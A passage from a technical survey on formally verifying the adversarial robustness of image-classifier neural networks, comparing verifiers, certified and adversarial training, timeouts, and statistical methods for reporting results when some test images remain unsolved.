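| 80% | 25% | 4.22% | 15.03% to 18.26% | 70 s | 3.23% |
| 90% | 25% | 4.93% | 17.97% to 18.76% | 22 s | 0.79% |

Removing 80% of the hidden layer's weights cut the timeouts by a factor of five and raised the ordinary error by only 0.04 percentage points. Removing 90% reduced the timeouts to 0.79% but raised the ordinary error to 4.93%. The adversarial error probably rose as well, since its lower bound rose by almost three points between the last two rows, although the ranges in those rows still overlap slightly.

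Tjeng and colleagues expected zero weights to make the mixed-integer program smaller and to remove the mixture of very large and very small coefficients that causes numerical trouble for solvers. But the solved images are for a network with 90% of its weights removed, so the computed distances are exact for that network and not for the original.

### Training for stable ReLUs

Researchers can also train a network to be easy to verify, instead of simplifying it after training. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) encouraged sparse weights, which alone made some intractable verification problems tractable. They then encouraged each ReLU to stay either active or inactive across all allowed perturbations, which sped up verification by a further factor of 4 to 13.

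Croce and colleagues pursue the same goal geometrically. The sides of a linear region are the places where a ReLU switches, so pushing them away from an image keeps the ReLUs around it stable. For each training image, they add a penalty to the usual training loss:

max(0, 1 − dB/γB) + max(0, 1 − dD/γD)

Here dB is the distance from the image to the nearest side of its linear region, and dD is the distance from the image to the decision boundary the network would have if that region's linear function held everywhere. dD is negative if the network misclassifies the image. The constants γB and γD are the target values for dB and dD.

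At the input (−0.5, 0) of the small network, dB is 0.25 in l∞. The rival's score is constant in that region, so its linear function has no decision boundary and the second term of the penalty is zero. With γB = 0.5, the penalty is 0.5, and training would push the switching lines of both ReLUs farther from the input.

The penalty can also remove the need for a search. If dD is no larger than dB, the nearest point on the decision boundary lies inside the image's own region, and dD is the exact distance. Croce and colleagues computed the exact l2 distance for nearly every image on the traffic-sign network, which was trained with this penalty. With normal training, the same architecture had dD no larger than dB for only 1.12% of the images.

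One experiment measured the penalty's effect on a complete verifier by running MIPVerify on 1,000 MNIST images at an l∞ radius of 0.1, with a limit of two minutes per image. On a normally trained convolutional network, verification took almost 2,000 minutes in total, so nearly every image timed out. On networks trained with the penalty, it took between 35 and 79 minutes and left at most a few images unsolved.

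A network can be robust without being easy to certify, as one of their comparisons shows. They trained MNIST networks with one hidden layer, using either the full penalty, which pushes away both the sides of the linear regions and the decision boundary, or only the decision-boundary term. The mean l2 attack distance was 1.69 for both networks, but the mean radius certified by a fast incomplete verifier was 0.69 with the full penalty and 0.35 with the decision-boundary term alone.

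The penalty also reduces accuracy, especially on harder data. On CIFAR-10, it raised a convolutional network's ordinary error from 24.6% to 34.6%. When the penalty was combined with adversarial training, the ordinary error was 35.4% and the adversarial error at a radius of 2/255 was between 47.9% and 54.2%. Xiao and colleagues' network with the same architecture had an ordinary error of 38.9% and an adversarial error between 50.1% and 54.1%.

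### Certified training

Certified training includes a verifier's bound in the training loss, so the network learns to improve that bound. The linear-programming and semidefinite rows in the first table of running times are early examples. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), the best current methods use interval arithmetic, even though its bounds are looser than those from these relaxations. Tighter relaxations make the training loss discontinuous and harder to minimise. Training with intervals also produces networks on which interval bounds are tight.

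Interval arithmetic alone is too pessimistic, however. In the small network at radius 1, the true class still leads by 0.5 after the worst perturbation, but the interval bound puts it 1 behind. Training on that bound alone would change a network that is already robust at that radius, and such unnecessary constraints cost accuracy. Current methods therefore mix the two estimates of the worst case:

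(1 − α) · (loss on an adversarial example) + α · (loss from the interval bound)

With α = 0 this is adversarial training, and with α = 1 it is pure interval training.

Melis and colleagues replace the first part with a comparison to a teacher, a second network that has already been adversarially trained. The new network is given a perturbed image and trained to match the teacher's output on the unperturbed one. They report that this method, AD-CERT, achieves the best certified accuracy so far on several benchmarks. In a like-for-like comparison, it certified up to 5.4 percentage points more test images than a method that matches the teacher's internal features.

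Training with a lower α puts less weight on tight bounds, so the most accurate of these networks probably need more branch and bound. Certified training doesn't eliminate timeouts, since α,β-CROWN still had some on all six networks that Kaulen tested for the 2026 competition.

### Conflicting evidence on adversarial training

Melis and colleagues describe adversarially trained networks as hard to verify, and Salman and colleagues found large gaps between certified radii and attack distances for these networks. But Carlini and colleagues found more than twice as many exact l∞ distances on an adversarially trained network as on a normally trained one.

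The disagreement arises partly because adversarial training is compared with different baselines. It compares poorly with certified training. In the two networks with 4,804 ReLUs, for example, it left more than four times as many ReLUs unstable as certified training did. Carlini and colleagues compared it with normal training instead.

Croce and colleagues' results allow a comparison with normal training on larger networks. They combined several attacks, a fast incomplete verifier, and MIPVerify with a limit of two minutes per image. The table covers convolutional networks at l∞ radii of 0.1 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (clothing pictures in the same format), 4/255 for traffic signs, and 2/255 for CIFAR-10.

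| Data | Training | Misclassified or vulnerable | Certified | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | normal | 74.0% | 0% | 26.0% |
| MNIST | adversarial | 3.0% | 0% | 97.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | normal | 96.0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | adversarial | 21.5% | 27.0% | 51.5% |
| Traffic signs | normal | 63.0% | 0.5% | 36.5% |
| Traffic signs | adversarial | 29.5% | 19.0% | 51.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | normal | 91.0% | 0% | 9.0% |
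| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 52.5% | 11.5% | 36.0% |

Adversarial training increased the unsolved share on all four datasets and the certified share on three of them. Both shares rose because attacks settle most images on a normally trained network, while an adversarially trained one leaves far more images that need a proof. Proofs also became easier to find, but not by enough to offset the larger number of images that needed one. Among the CIFAR-10 images without a known adversarial example, the verifiers certified none on the normally trained network and about a quarter on the adversarially trained one.

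Carlini and colleagues needed a proof close to the exact distance for every problem on both networks, so having many easy adversarial examples could not raise the share of problems solved. Their result is therefore better evidence that adversarial training helps with exact distances, though only for networks with fewer than 100 hidden units.

Sparse weights may matter more than adversarial training. Tjeng and colleagues write that adversarial training alone is enough to make many more ReLUs provably stable, but they also penalised the absolute size of the weights when training those networks, which pushes many weights towards zero. MIPVerify left only 3% of the test images unsolved on their convolutional MNIST network at a radius of 0.1, compared with 97% on the similar network in the table. The time limit was 20 minutes per image on the first network and two minutes on the second, but that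 can't explain most of the difference, because at least half of the images on the first network needed no branching. The penalty on the weights is the likelier cause, which would fit Xiao and colleagues' finding that sparsity alone can make verification tractable.

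## How much of a test set has been solved

Complete verifiers have determined, for every image in test sets of 10,000, whether an adversarial example lies within one fixed radius. But researchers have computed the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example for far fewer images, mostly on small networks or on networks trained to make the computation easy.

### Answers at one fixed radius

Tjeng and colleagues ran MIPVerify on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets with a limit of 1,200 seconds per search. When some searches timed out, the table gives the adversarial error as a range, and the width of that range is the undecided share. The last column gives the share that a PGD attack and the best earlier proof method together left undecided.

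| Data and ReLUs | Training | Radius (l∞) | Adversarial error | Undecided | Undecided before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4,804 | linear program | 0.1 | 4.38% | 0% | 1.71% |
| MNIST, 4,804 | linear program | 0.2 | 10.68% | 0% | 7.96% |
| MNIST, 4,804 | linear program | 0.3 | 25.79% | 0% | 12.33% |
| MNIST, 4,804 | linear program | 0.4 | 48.98% | 0% | 23.27% |
| MNIST, 4,804 | adversarial | 0.1 | 4.21–7.21% | 3.00% | – |
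| MNIST, 48,064 | linear program | 0.1 | 2.73–2.74% | 0.01% | 1.83% |
| MNIST, 48,064 | linear program | 0.3 | 24.12–24.19% | 0.07% | 22.28% |
| MNIST, 400 | adversarial | 0.1 | 9.74% | 0% | 6.38% |
| MNIST, 500 | semidefinite program | 0.1 | 14.36–30.81% | 16.45% | 23.26% |
| CIFAR-10, 6,244 | linear program | 2/255 | 49.84–50.20% | 0.36% | 5.36% |
| CIFAR-10, 107,496 | linear program | 8/255 | 77.29–77.60% | 0.31% | 2.00% |

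MIPVerify decided every image in five of the eleven rows. This took about ten hours on a computer with eight processors for the 400-ReLU network, and for the 4,804-ReLU network at radius 0.1. At the average time per image, the 500-ReLU network would have taken the same computer 36 days, and a sixth of its images still timed out.

The 0.31% of the test set left open for the largest network makes MIPVerify look more successful than it was, because the network misclassifies 72.93% of the unperturbed images and only the other 27.07% needed a query. MIPVerify found adversarial examples for 4.36% of the test set and certified 22.40%, so the open images make up 1.1% of those that needed a query. That is still few, but the network was trained on a linear-programming bound, which made it easy to certify, and it is too inaccurate to be useful.

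All the networks in the table had some form of robust training, so the results can't be generalized to normally trained networks. In Croce and colleagues' test, MIPVerify timed out on nearly every image for a normally trained MNIST network.

More recent runs also leave some images undecided. When Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six certifiably trained networks, about 5% of queries timed out. The networks and radii were different from those used with MIPVerify, so the results aren't directly comparable.

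*FocusBranch* (2026) covers perturbations that change a few pixels by any amount, with size measured by the number of pixels changed (the l0 norm). With a 30-minute limit for most networks, the verifier settled 2,799 of 3,189 queries, or 87.8%. It settled 99.8% of queries for three pixels, 98.8% for four and 86.6% for five. The largest network and the CIFAR-10 network are included only in the three-pixel figure, because their bounds were already loose at three pixels. Including them would probably lower the figures for more pixels.

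Fixed-radius results are more informative in l0 than in other norms because l0 distances are whole numbers. If no change to four pixels alters the network's prediction but some change to five does, the minimal distance is exactly five. In l∞, two such results give only a lower and an upper bound on the distance.

### Exact distances on 100 images per network

Croce and colleagues computed exact distances for nearly a whole traffic-sign test set, but they used a network trained to make the computation easy. Marro and Lombardi used 18 networks, all of them small.

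Bosman and colleagues tested a wider range of networks, including some with more than 200,000 neurons, and recorded in detail where the searches failed. They searched for l∞ distances on a grid of radii, allowed one hour per query, and used only correctly classified images.

| | MNIST, fully connected | MNIST, convolutional | CIFAR-10 and traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images per network | first 100 test and first 100 training images | the same | 100 random test and 100 random training images |
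| Radii | 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002 | the same | 0 to 0.4 in steps of 1/255 |
| Verifier | BaB, a branch-and-bound program | α,β-CROWN | α,β-CROWN |
| Hardware | one processor core per query | machines with four 11 GB GPUs | the same |

They describe the quality of the results with three measures:

- A *critical termination* is a timeout or memory failure at a radius between the largest certified radius and the smallest radius at which the verifier found an adversarial example. The measure is the share of images with at least one such failure.
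- An *unsolved instance* is an image for which no query at any radius produced an answer. This is a much stricter condition than having an open bracket, so "wholly unsolved" is a clearer name.
- The *verification gap* is the width of the bracket, averaged over the images that are not wholly unsolved. It cannot be smaller than one grid step, which is 0.002 for MNIST and about 0.004 for the other datasets.

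The easiest case was a set of 12 normally trained, fully connected MNIST networks with up to about 3,000 neurons. Only 2.6% of the searches had a critical termination, and no image was wholly unsolved. The 2,301 searches still took 8,132 processor-hours, or about 3.5 hours each. At that rate, computing one network's distances for the full MNIST test set would take four processor-years. Tjeng and colleagues' ten-hour runs used about 80 processor-hours, though on networks easier to verify.

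The table gives test-set results for some of the networks, including two of those 12. "PGD" means training on adversarial examples generated by PGD, and DiffAI is a form of certified training.

| Network | Neurons | Training | Critical terminations | Wholly unsolved | Mean bracket width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 512 | normal | 4.9% | 0% | 0.002 |
| | | PGD | 35.1% | 0% | 0.003 |
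| MNIST, fully connected | 3,000 | normal | 19.4% | 0% | 0.003 |
| | | PGD | 31.2% | 0% | 0.003 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 5,000 | normal | 76.3% | 0% | 0.012 |
| | | DiffAI | 73.2% | 0% | 0.006 |
| | | PGD | 98.0% | 0% | 0.037 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 8,000 | normal | 78.0% | 0% | 0.016 |
| | | PGD, radius 0.3 | 100% | 0% | 0.036 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 1,000 | normal | 25.0% | 0% | 0.005 |
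| | | PGD | 66.7% | 0% | 0.005 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 221,000 | normal | 85.4% | 0% | 0.016 |
| | | PGD | 100% | 0% | 0.048 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 6,000 | normal | 43.9% | 29.8% | 0.008 |
| | | PGD | 29.8% | 61.7% | 0.023 |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 14,000 | normal | 12.2% | 18.9% | 0.004 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62,000 | normal | 39.1% | 21.9% | 0.007 |
| | | PGD | 50.9% | 47.2% | 0.046 |

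On the convolutional MNIST networks, between 73% and 100% of the images had a critical termination, but the brackets were often fairly narrow. For the DiffAI network, the mean certified radius was 0.149 and the mean bracket width was 0.006. For the network with critical terminations on every image, the figures were 0.288 and 0.036, so the distances are uncertain by roughly an eighth. The worst case was the larger network trained with PGD at radius 0.1, where the mean certified radius was 0.133 and the mean bracket width was 0.053.

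The zeros in the "wholly unsolved" column need some care, because one adversarial example at any radius takes an image out of that column even if the verifier certified nothing. This happened on the convolutional traffic-sign networks, where the lower ends of the brackets were generally zero, so the mean bracket widths for these networks are little more than attack distances. The zeros for MNIST may also be slightly wrong. For the larger convolutional network trained with PGD at radius 0.1, the main results give 0%, but an appendix lists 16 test images on which every query failed.

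On CIFAR-10, between 19% and 62% of the images were completely unsolved, depending on the network. For the adversarially trained convolutional network, the two kinds of failure add up to 98%, so only about 2% of the images had a bracket as narrow as the grid allows. These percentages come from small samples, because the networks misclassified many of the 100 images. The least accurate network classified only 37% of the CIFAR-10 test set correctly.

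The residual network did best of the CIFAR-10 networks, with about 69% of its brackets closed to one grid step. But its mean certified radius was below 0.0005, and the smallest nonzero certified radius on this grid is 0.0039, so at most about one image in eight can have had a nonzero certified radius. For most of the others, the computation showed only that an adversarial example exists within 1/255, the smallest change a standard image file can store.

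Even a basic attack could find adversarial examples for some of the wholly unsolved images. A separate PGD attack reduced the residual network's accuracy to 0.0% at a radius of 4/255, which means it succeeded on practically every image. The verifier's queries on the unsolved images probably failed before they could return an adversarial example. Including the attack's results would have given each of these images an upper bound.

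Memory seems to have limited the results as much as time did. On the fully connected traffic-sign networks, 3,648 queries timed out and none ended in another error. On the convolutional ones, 6,852 queries ended in an error and none timed out. Most of these errors were probably memory failures, which a longer time limit would not have prevented. GPUs with more than 11 GB of memory might have solved many more images, so the percentages depend on the hardware as well as the networks.

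Adversarial training usually increased the number of failures, for reasons discussed in the previous section. On the 512-neuron MNIST network, PGD training raised the number of timeouts from 3 to 178.

The GPU experiments took almost 12,000 GPU-hours in total for 26 networks. Bosman and colleagues argue that it is enough to compute distances for a sample of a dataset. They checked this on five of the fully connected MNIST networks by adding 400 other training images, and found no significant difference between the two samples' distributions of distances. For one network, the mean distance was 0.072 on the first sample and 0.067 on the second.

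A sample of 100 images is less useful for estimating a small adversarial error. If the true error is 4.38%, a random sample of that size typically misses it by about two percentage points. Tjeng and colleagues could report the second decimal place because they had settled all 10,000 images.

Where the searches succeeded, the distances showed differences between networks that testing at a single radius would have missed. At a radius of 0.012, one of the fully connected MNIST networks was robust on 100% of the training images it classified correctly, and another on 93%. At 0.04, the order reversed, with 49% for the first network and 66% for the second. Scionis and colleagues had found such reversals using attack distances, but weak attacks could have caused those, whereas these are proven.

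### Verifying similar images together

Most verifiers start from scratch on every image, although a test set contains many similar ones. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) describes BaVerLy, a verifier that checks several images with one mixed-integer program. BaVerLy extends MIPVerify and remains complete.

Merging the images themselves works badly. Even the two closest images in the MNIST test set differ by 0.33 in some pixel, about ten times a typical test radius. A region large enough to contain both would include many inputs that are near neither, and more ReLUs would be unstable over it. BaVerLy therefore merges images at a later layer, where the network has already discarded many of the differences between images of the same class:

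1. Run the network on every image and record which ReLUs are on.
2. Group images that have the same predicted class and similar on/off patterns. The verifier learns during the run which group size saves the most time, up to a maximum of four or eight images.
3. Bound the neurons for each image separately up to the chosen layer.
4. From that layer on, solve one program that asks whether any image in the group has an adversarial example.
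5. If there is none, certify the whole group. Otherwise, the solution points to one suspect image. Check that image alone and continue with the rest of the group, reusing the bounds already computed.

In one test, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen merged images at the input instead. After ten hours, this version had certified at most two of 100 images, while BaVerLy settled all the correctly classified ones in 1.4 hours.

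The table compares BaVerLy with MIPVerify on the first 100 test images. Both verifiers settled every image that the network classified correctly.

| Network | ReLUs | Radius (l∞) | Certified | MIPVerify | BaVerLy | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 5,704 | 0.03 | 98 of 100 | 32.0 h | 12.0 h | 2.6 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 3,604 | 0.1 | 69 of 88 | 27.9 h | 19.3 h | 1.4 |
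| MNIST, 5 layers of 100 | 500 | 0.03 | 84 of 92 | 11.7 h | 4.9 h | 2.4 |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 100 | 600 | 0.03 | 80 of 92 | 18.9 h | 11.8 h | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 7,144 | 0.001 | 49 of 50 | 4.0 h | 2.4 h | 1.6 |

The gains were larger when all 100 images came from the same class, because the verifier had more similar images to choose from. The speedup averaged 2.3 times and reached 4.1 times at best, which cut a run from 24 hours to 6. Larger sets should help for the same reason. At a radius of 0.00001, the time per image was up to four times shorter with 1,000 images than with 10.

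At 12 hours per 100 images, solving the full MNIST test set for the first network in the table would take about 50 days. The CIFAR-10 result is for a radius of only about a quarter of one brightness step, on a network with 48% accuracy.

The saving comes mainly from images that are easy to certify. The network was less confident about the images that BaVerLy had to check separately, and at least half of them had an adversarial example. The method therefore frees time for difficult images but does not make them much easier. In computing exact distances by bisection, it would probably help most at the start, when every image needs a query at the same radius. After a few answers, the images would need different radii and could no longer be combined in one program.

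### Running cheap verifiers first

Another way to stretch a fixed budget is to try a fast verifier on every image and use a slow one only on what remains. If the fast verifier takes time T1 per image and certifies n of N images, the total time is

N·T1 + (N − n)·T2,

where T2 is the slow verifier's time per image. The saving depends mostly on n.

Maleki and colleagues tested this with two incomplete verifiers on two MNIST networks, each with 500 hidden units. One network was trained with a semidefinite bound and the other with a linear-programming bound. The fast verifier uses linear programming, and the slow one uses a semidefinite program, a tighter relaxation that also constrains products of variables. The table gives the results at an l∞ radius of 0.1.

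| Method | Semidefinite training: certified | Time per image | Linear-programming training: certified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast verifier | 42% | not reported | 82% | not reported |
| slow verifier | 88% | 329 min | 88% | 329 min |
| fast, then slow | 88% | 191 min | 88% | 59 min |
| with stepwise tightening | 88% | 134 min | 88% | 42 min |
| with some steps skipped | 88% | 111 min | 88% | 35 min |

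The third row follows from the formula. The fast verifier certified 42% of the images on the first network and 82% on the second. Maleki and colleagues count its time as zero, so the total time fell by the same percentages. The last two rows apply the same idea inside the slow verifier, which first solves the semidefinite program without some of its constraints and adds them back only if the image remains uncertified. Skipping steps that barely improve the bound brought the total saving to 66% on the first network and 89.5% on the second.

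PGD found adversarial examples for 10% of the images on the first network and 12% on the second. Together, PGD and the certificates decided all but 2% of the images on the first network and all of them on the second, without a complete verifier.

These speedups are large, but the method is very slow. At 111 minutes each, 10,000 test images would take about two years on the six-core computer that Maleki and colleagues used. MIPVerify averaged just over five minutes per image on a network that had the same number of hidden units and was also trained on a semidefinite bound, though it left 16.45% of the images undecided.

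The cascade saves less when the fast verifier certifies few images. On the first network at radius 0.25, it certified only 14% of images. Stepwise tightening then took 177 minutes per image, compared with 156 for the slow verifier alone, because most of the early steps failed. Skipping steps reduced this to 72 minutes.

Combining verifiers can also settle more images. At the same radius, the slow verifier certified 22% of the images by itself, and the combination certified 36%. A tighter relaxation should certify every image that a looser one does, but the semidefinite solver failed to converge on some images.

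The same can happen with a complete verifier under a time limit. On the 500-ReLU network in the first table, Tjeng and colleagues note that an earlier semidefinite method had certified 372 images on which MIPVerify timed out. Adding those certificates would reduce the undecided share from 16.45% to 12.73% without further search.

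## What can be concluded from a partly solved test set

When some test points are unsolved, the result for the whole test set is a range instead of a single figure. The range is certain to contain the true value because it allows for every possible answer on the unsolved points. A more precise figure requires an assumption about those points, and the simplest assumption, that they resemble the solved ones, is usually wrong.

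### The range for an adversarial error

Tjeng and colleagues tested a 500-ReLU MNIST network on 10,000 test images at an l∞ radius of 0.1. MIPVerify certified 6,919 images as robust and left 1,645 undecided. The other 1,436 were either misclassified or had a known adversarial example. The adversarial error is therefore between 14.36%, if all the undecided images are robust, and 30.81%, if none are.

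Any valid certificate lowers the top of this range and any adversarial example raises the bottom, whichever program produced it. The earlier semidefinite method adds 372 certificates, so at most 2,709 images can fail and the range becomes 14.36% to 27.09%.

Leaving out the undecided images gives an error of 17.2% (1,436 failures among 8,355 images). But 1,151 of those failures are images that the network misclassifies or that PGD broke, and every undecided image survived PGD. Among the decided images that survived PGD, MIPVerify found adversarial examples for only 4.0%. Applying that rate to the 1,645 undecided images gives an error of 15.0% for the full test set. This estimate may be too low, because images whose exact distance is close to the radius are both harder to decide and easier for PGD to miss. Both estimates fall inside the range, but neither is a bound.

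Two networks can be ranked if their ranges of possible adversarial error don't overlap, however wide those ranges are. The 500-ReLU network has a wide range, but all of it is above the 400-ReLU network's exact error of 9.74%, so the 400-ReLU network does better. The adversarially trained network with 4,804 ReLUs has a much narrower range, from 4.21% to 7.21%, but this includes the 4.38% error of the network of the same size with certified training. The adversarially trained network could therefore be slightly better or clearly worse.

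Papers that report only the certified share give a lower bound on robust accuracy but no upper bound. Maleki and colleagues point out that this share depends on the tightness of the verifier as well as on the network, so a low figure may be due to a loose verifier or to a network that is not very robust.

### The range for a mean distance

The mean exact distance lies between the mean of the lower bounds and the mean of the upper bounds. Computing this range requires a search that returns both bounds even when it runs out of time, as the procedure in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* does.

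When Reluplex timed out, Carlini and colleagues used the smallest adversarial distance found by then. For the normally trained network in l∞, the resulting mean of 0.061 over all 90 problems is therefore only an upper bound on the mean exact distance. Without lower bounds for the 52 unsolved problems, we can assume only that each of their distances is at least zero. The 38 solved problems have a mean of 0.038, so the mean over all 90 is at least 38 × 0.038 / 90, or 0.016. A range of 0.016 to 0.061 is too wide to be very informative, and recording the last certified radius before each timeout would probably have narrowed it considerably.

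Bosman and colleagues recorded both lower and upper bounds on the minimal perturbation. The table gives their test-set results for the smaller convolutional MNIST network, excluding a few images on which every query failed.

| Training | Mean certified radius | Mean bracket width | Range for the mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal | 0.138 | 0.012 | 0.138 to 0.150 |
| DiffAI | 0.149 | 0.006 | 0.149 to 0.155 |
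| PGD | 0.159 | 0.037 | 0.159 to 0.196 |

On these images the PGD network has the largest mean distance, even though 98% of its searches had a failure inside the bracket. The ranges for the normal and DiffAI networks overlap slightly, so their order is undetermined.

Bosman and colleagues also tested whether the lower and upper ends of the brackets had significantly different distributions, and took the lack of a significant difference as a sign of precision. This can mislead when few images are left, so the bracket width is the better measure. For one CIFAR-10 network, the test found no significant difference on the 17 images with any answer, but the mean bracket width was 0.017, nearly half the mean certified radius of 0.036.

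### Why the solved points are not a random sample

The problems that Carlini and colleagues solved had much smaller attack distances than the unsolved ones, for both networks and both norms. The last column is calculated from the means for the solved problems and for all 90.

| Training | Norm | Solved | Mean attack distance, solved | Mean attack distance, unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal | l∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.078 |
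| normal | l1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 7.95 |
| adversarial | l∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.29 |
| adversarial | l1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 12.5 |

A likely reason is that the search never has to go beyond the attack distance, and a small region has few unstable ReLUs. The solved problems are therefore mostly those with nearby adversarial examples, so their average minimal distance understates the network's robustness.

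At a fixed radius, by contrast, the undecided images tend to be those whose exact distance is close to that radius, so dropping them could bias the error in either direction.

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) offers a more systematic way to examine the selection. It describes each query by several measurable features and calculates how well each feature separates timeouts from solved queries. According to the paper, analyses without such a profile generally go no further than counting the timeouts.

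Including only the solved problems can distort a comparison between two networks more than it distorts either network's average, because a verifier solves different problems for each network. The attack distances, which are available for all 90 problems, show how large this distortion is.

| Norm | Problems compared | Normal training | Adversarial training | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | those solved for each network | 0.042 | 0.211 | 5.0 |
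| l∞ | the 35 solved for both | 0.042 | 0.18 | 4.3 |
| l∞ | all 90 | 0.063 | 0.219 | 3.5 |
| l1 | those solved for each network | 1.94 | 6.44 | 3.3 |
| l1 | all 90 | 7.55 | 8.19 | 1.1 |

Over all 90 problems, adversarial training increased the l1 attack distance by only 8%. The distance seems to have more than tripled if each network is judged only on the problems solved for it. Carlini and colleagues avoided this misleading comparison by leaving the l1 results out of their test of the defence.

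The l∞ comparison uses the 35 problems solved for both networks, so it compares them on the same problems, but those 35 are not a random sample of the full set. The attack distances grew by a factor of 4.3 on these problems and 3.5 on the full set, so the reported 4.2-fold increase in exact distance may be too high for the full set.

Replacing unsolved inputs with new ones until enough have been solved would remove timeouts from the results, but the sample would then contain only images that the verifier solves quickly. Bosman and colleagues had very few solved images for some CIFAR-10 networks, but chose not to add others selected for being verifiable because this would bias the results towards easy images.

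### Sampling error

Testing only some of the available images adds a separate uncertainty, even if the verifier solves every one of them. For a random sample of n images in which a share p fails, the usual 95% confidence interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

An interval calculated this way contains the true share in about 95% of samples. The approximation is poor if only a few images fail.

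Suppose a researcher had tested 500 random images on the 500-ReLU network and found 72 failures and 82 undecided images. The failure rate on those images would be between 14.4% and 30.8%, depending on how many of the undecided images are failures. Sampling error extends this range by 3.1 points at the bottom and 4.0 points at the top, to between 11.3% and 34.8%. Testing more images would shrink only the sampling error. Reducing the uncertainty from undecided images takes more time per image or a better verifier.

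Testing all 10,000 images removes the sampling error for that test set. Sampling error remains for claims about new images from the same source, but with 10,000 images it widens the range by less than one percentage point at either end.

The formula assumes that the sample is random and its members are independent. Carlini and colleagues took their 90 problems from only ten arbitrarily picked images, and the attack's large errors clustered by image, so the problems carry much less information than 90 separate images would. Carlini and colleagues call it an open question how to choose points that represent a network's behaviour.

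Comparing two networks on the same images usually reduces the sampling error. Bosman and colleagues ranked test images by certified radius on each of 12 fully connected MNIST networks. The correlation between two networks' rankings averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.13 to 0.72. So some images are robust on most networks, and using the same images for both networks cancels part of the variation between images.

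### The log-normal fit

If the distances followed a known type of distribution, a researcher could estimate it from a small sample and use it to describe the rest. Bosman and colleagues tested the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the distances follow a bell curve. With about 100 images per network, they did not reject this fit for 11 of the 12 normally trained, fully connected MNIST networks.

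They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest vertical gap between the observed cumulative curve and the fitted one and multiplies it by √n. The standard 5% threshold allows a gap of up to about 0.14 with 100 images, but only about 0.07 with 400. Fitting the curve to the same images also makes the standard threshold too lenient. Passing the test with 100 images is therefore fairly weak evidence that the fitted curve is right.

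When Bosman and colleagues repeated the test with 400 images on five of the networks, it rejected the log-normal fit. They attribute this to the test's strictness with large samples, especially when the distances lie on a grid, which may be right. The rejection still means that the distances probably don't follow the curve exactly, though the fitted curves look close to the data.

The fit did worse elsewhere. Bosman and colleagues tested 29 other networks, including adversarially trained, convolutional, CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign networks:

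- 7 passed on both training and test images;
- 16 failed on at least one of the two;
- 6 could not take the test, because some certified radii were zero and zero has no logarithm.

Several of the seven that passed had at most 25 solved test images, too few to detect anything but a large misfit. The tests also used certified radii instead of exact distances, so where the brackets are wide, the shape of the curve may depend more on the verifier than on the network.

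Bosman and colleagues see the curve as a way to reason about inputs whose distances nobody has computed. This works for inputs left out at random. For unsolved inputs, though, the curve is biased because it was fitted only to solved ones, and checking how well it fits those can't detect the bias.

### The robustness margin

Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Margin*, propose summarising a network by a low quantile of its distances. The robustness margin for a chosen share σ, such as 5%, is the radius within which only that share of correctly classified inputs has an adversarial example. The user picks an acceptable failure rate and gets a radius, whereas adversarial error is the failure rate at a radius the user picks.

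They give two ways to calculate a confidence interval for the margin. The non-parametric estimator assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. It sorts the n distances and takes the ones at positions

l = B(α/2) + 1 and u = B(1 − α/2) + 1.

Here B is the inverse cumulative binomial distribution for n trials with success probability σ, and 1 − α is the confidence level. For 100 images, σ = 5% and 95% confidence, l is 2 and u is 11, so the interval runs from the second-smallest distance to the eleventh-smallest.

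The k-th smallest exact distance always lies between the k-th smallest certified radius and the k-th smallest attack distance. With 100 random images, a researcher could use the second-smallest certified radius and the eleventh-smallest attack distance as the ends of an interval for the margin. This interval is wider than one based on exact distances, but still valid. Wide brackets far above the margin don't affect it, whereas a mean needs a narrow bracket for every image. Images with no certified radius count as zero, however, and can pull the lower end of the interval down to zero.

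The parametric estimator assumes that the distances are log-normal. If m and s are the mean and standard deviation of their natural logarithms, the estimated 5% margin is

e^(m − 1.645·s).

With a median distance of 0.06 and s = 0.5, this is about 0.026. The confidence interval comes from the noncentral t distribution, which accounts for the uncertainty in both m and s. This estimator needs a smaller sample because it uses every distance, but an unsolved image anywhere in the distribution can affect it.

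Kielhöfer and colleagues compared the estimators on three fully connected MNIST networks, using precomputed distances. For each sample size from 10 to 850, they drew 1,000 samples and checked whether the intervals for two networks overlapped. The parametric estimator reliably identified the more robust network with about 100 distances, while the non-parametric one needed at least 200. When the sample was too small, both usually gave overlapping intervals rather than ranking the wrong network as more robust.

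With fewer than 20 distances, however, the non-parametric estimator often indicated that one of two equally robust networks was more robust. It is unreliable there because the distances may all exceed the true 5% margin, in which case even the smallest is too large. For 20 random distances, the chance of this is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Reducing it below 2.5% takes 72 distances.

The log-normal fit had failed for one of the three networks, but the parametric intervals for that network still overlapped with the reference value, which suggests that a moderate misfit does little harm. But three similar networks are a narrow test, as Kielhöfer and colleagues acknowledge, and the fit fails more badly on many others. The margin also excludes misclassified inputs, so a network can have a large margin and poor accuracy.

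One recommendation is to compute more distances only until the two confidence intervals separate, which avoids unnecessary computation. However, each additional check makes it more likely that the intervals will separate by chance, so a researcher who plans to check repeatedly should use a stricter confidence level.

### Retrained copies of the same model

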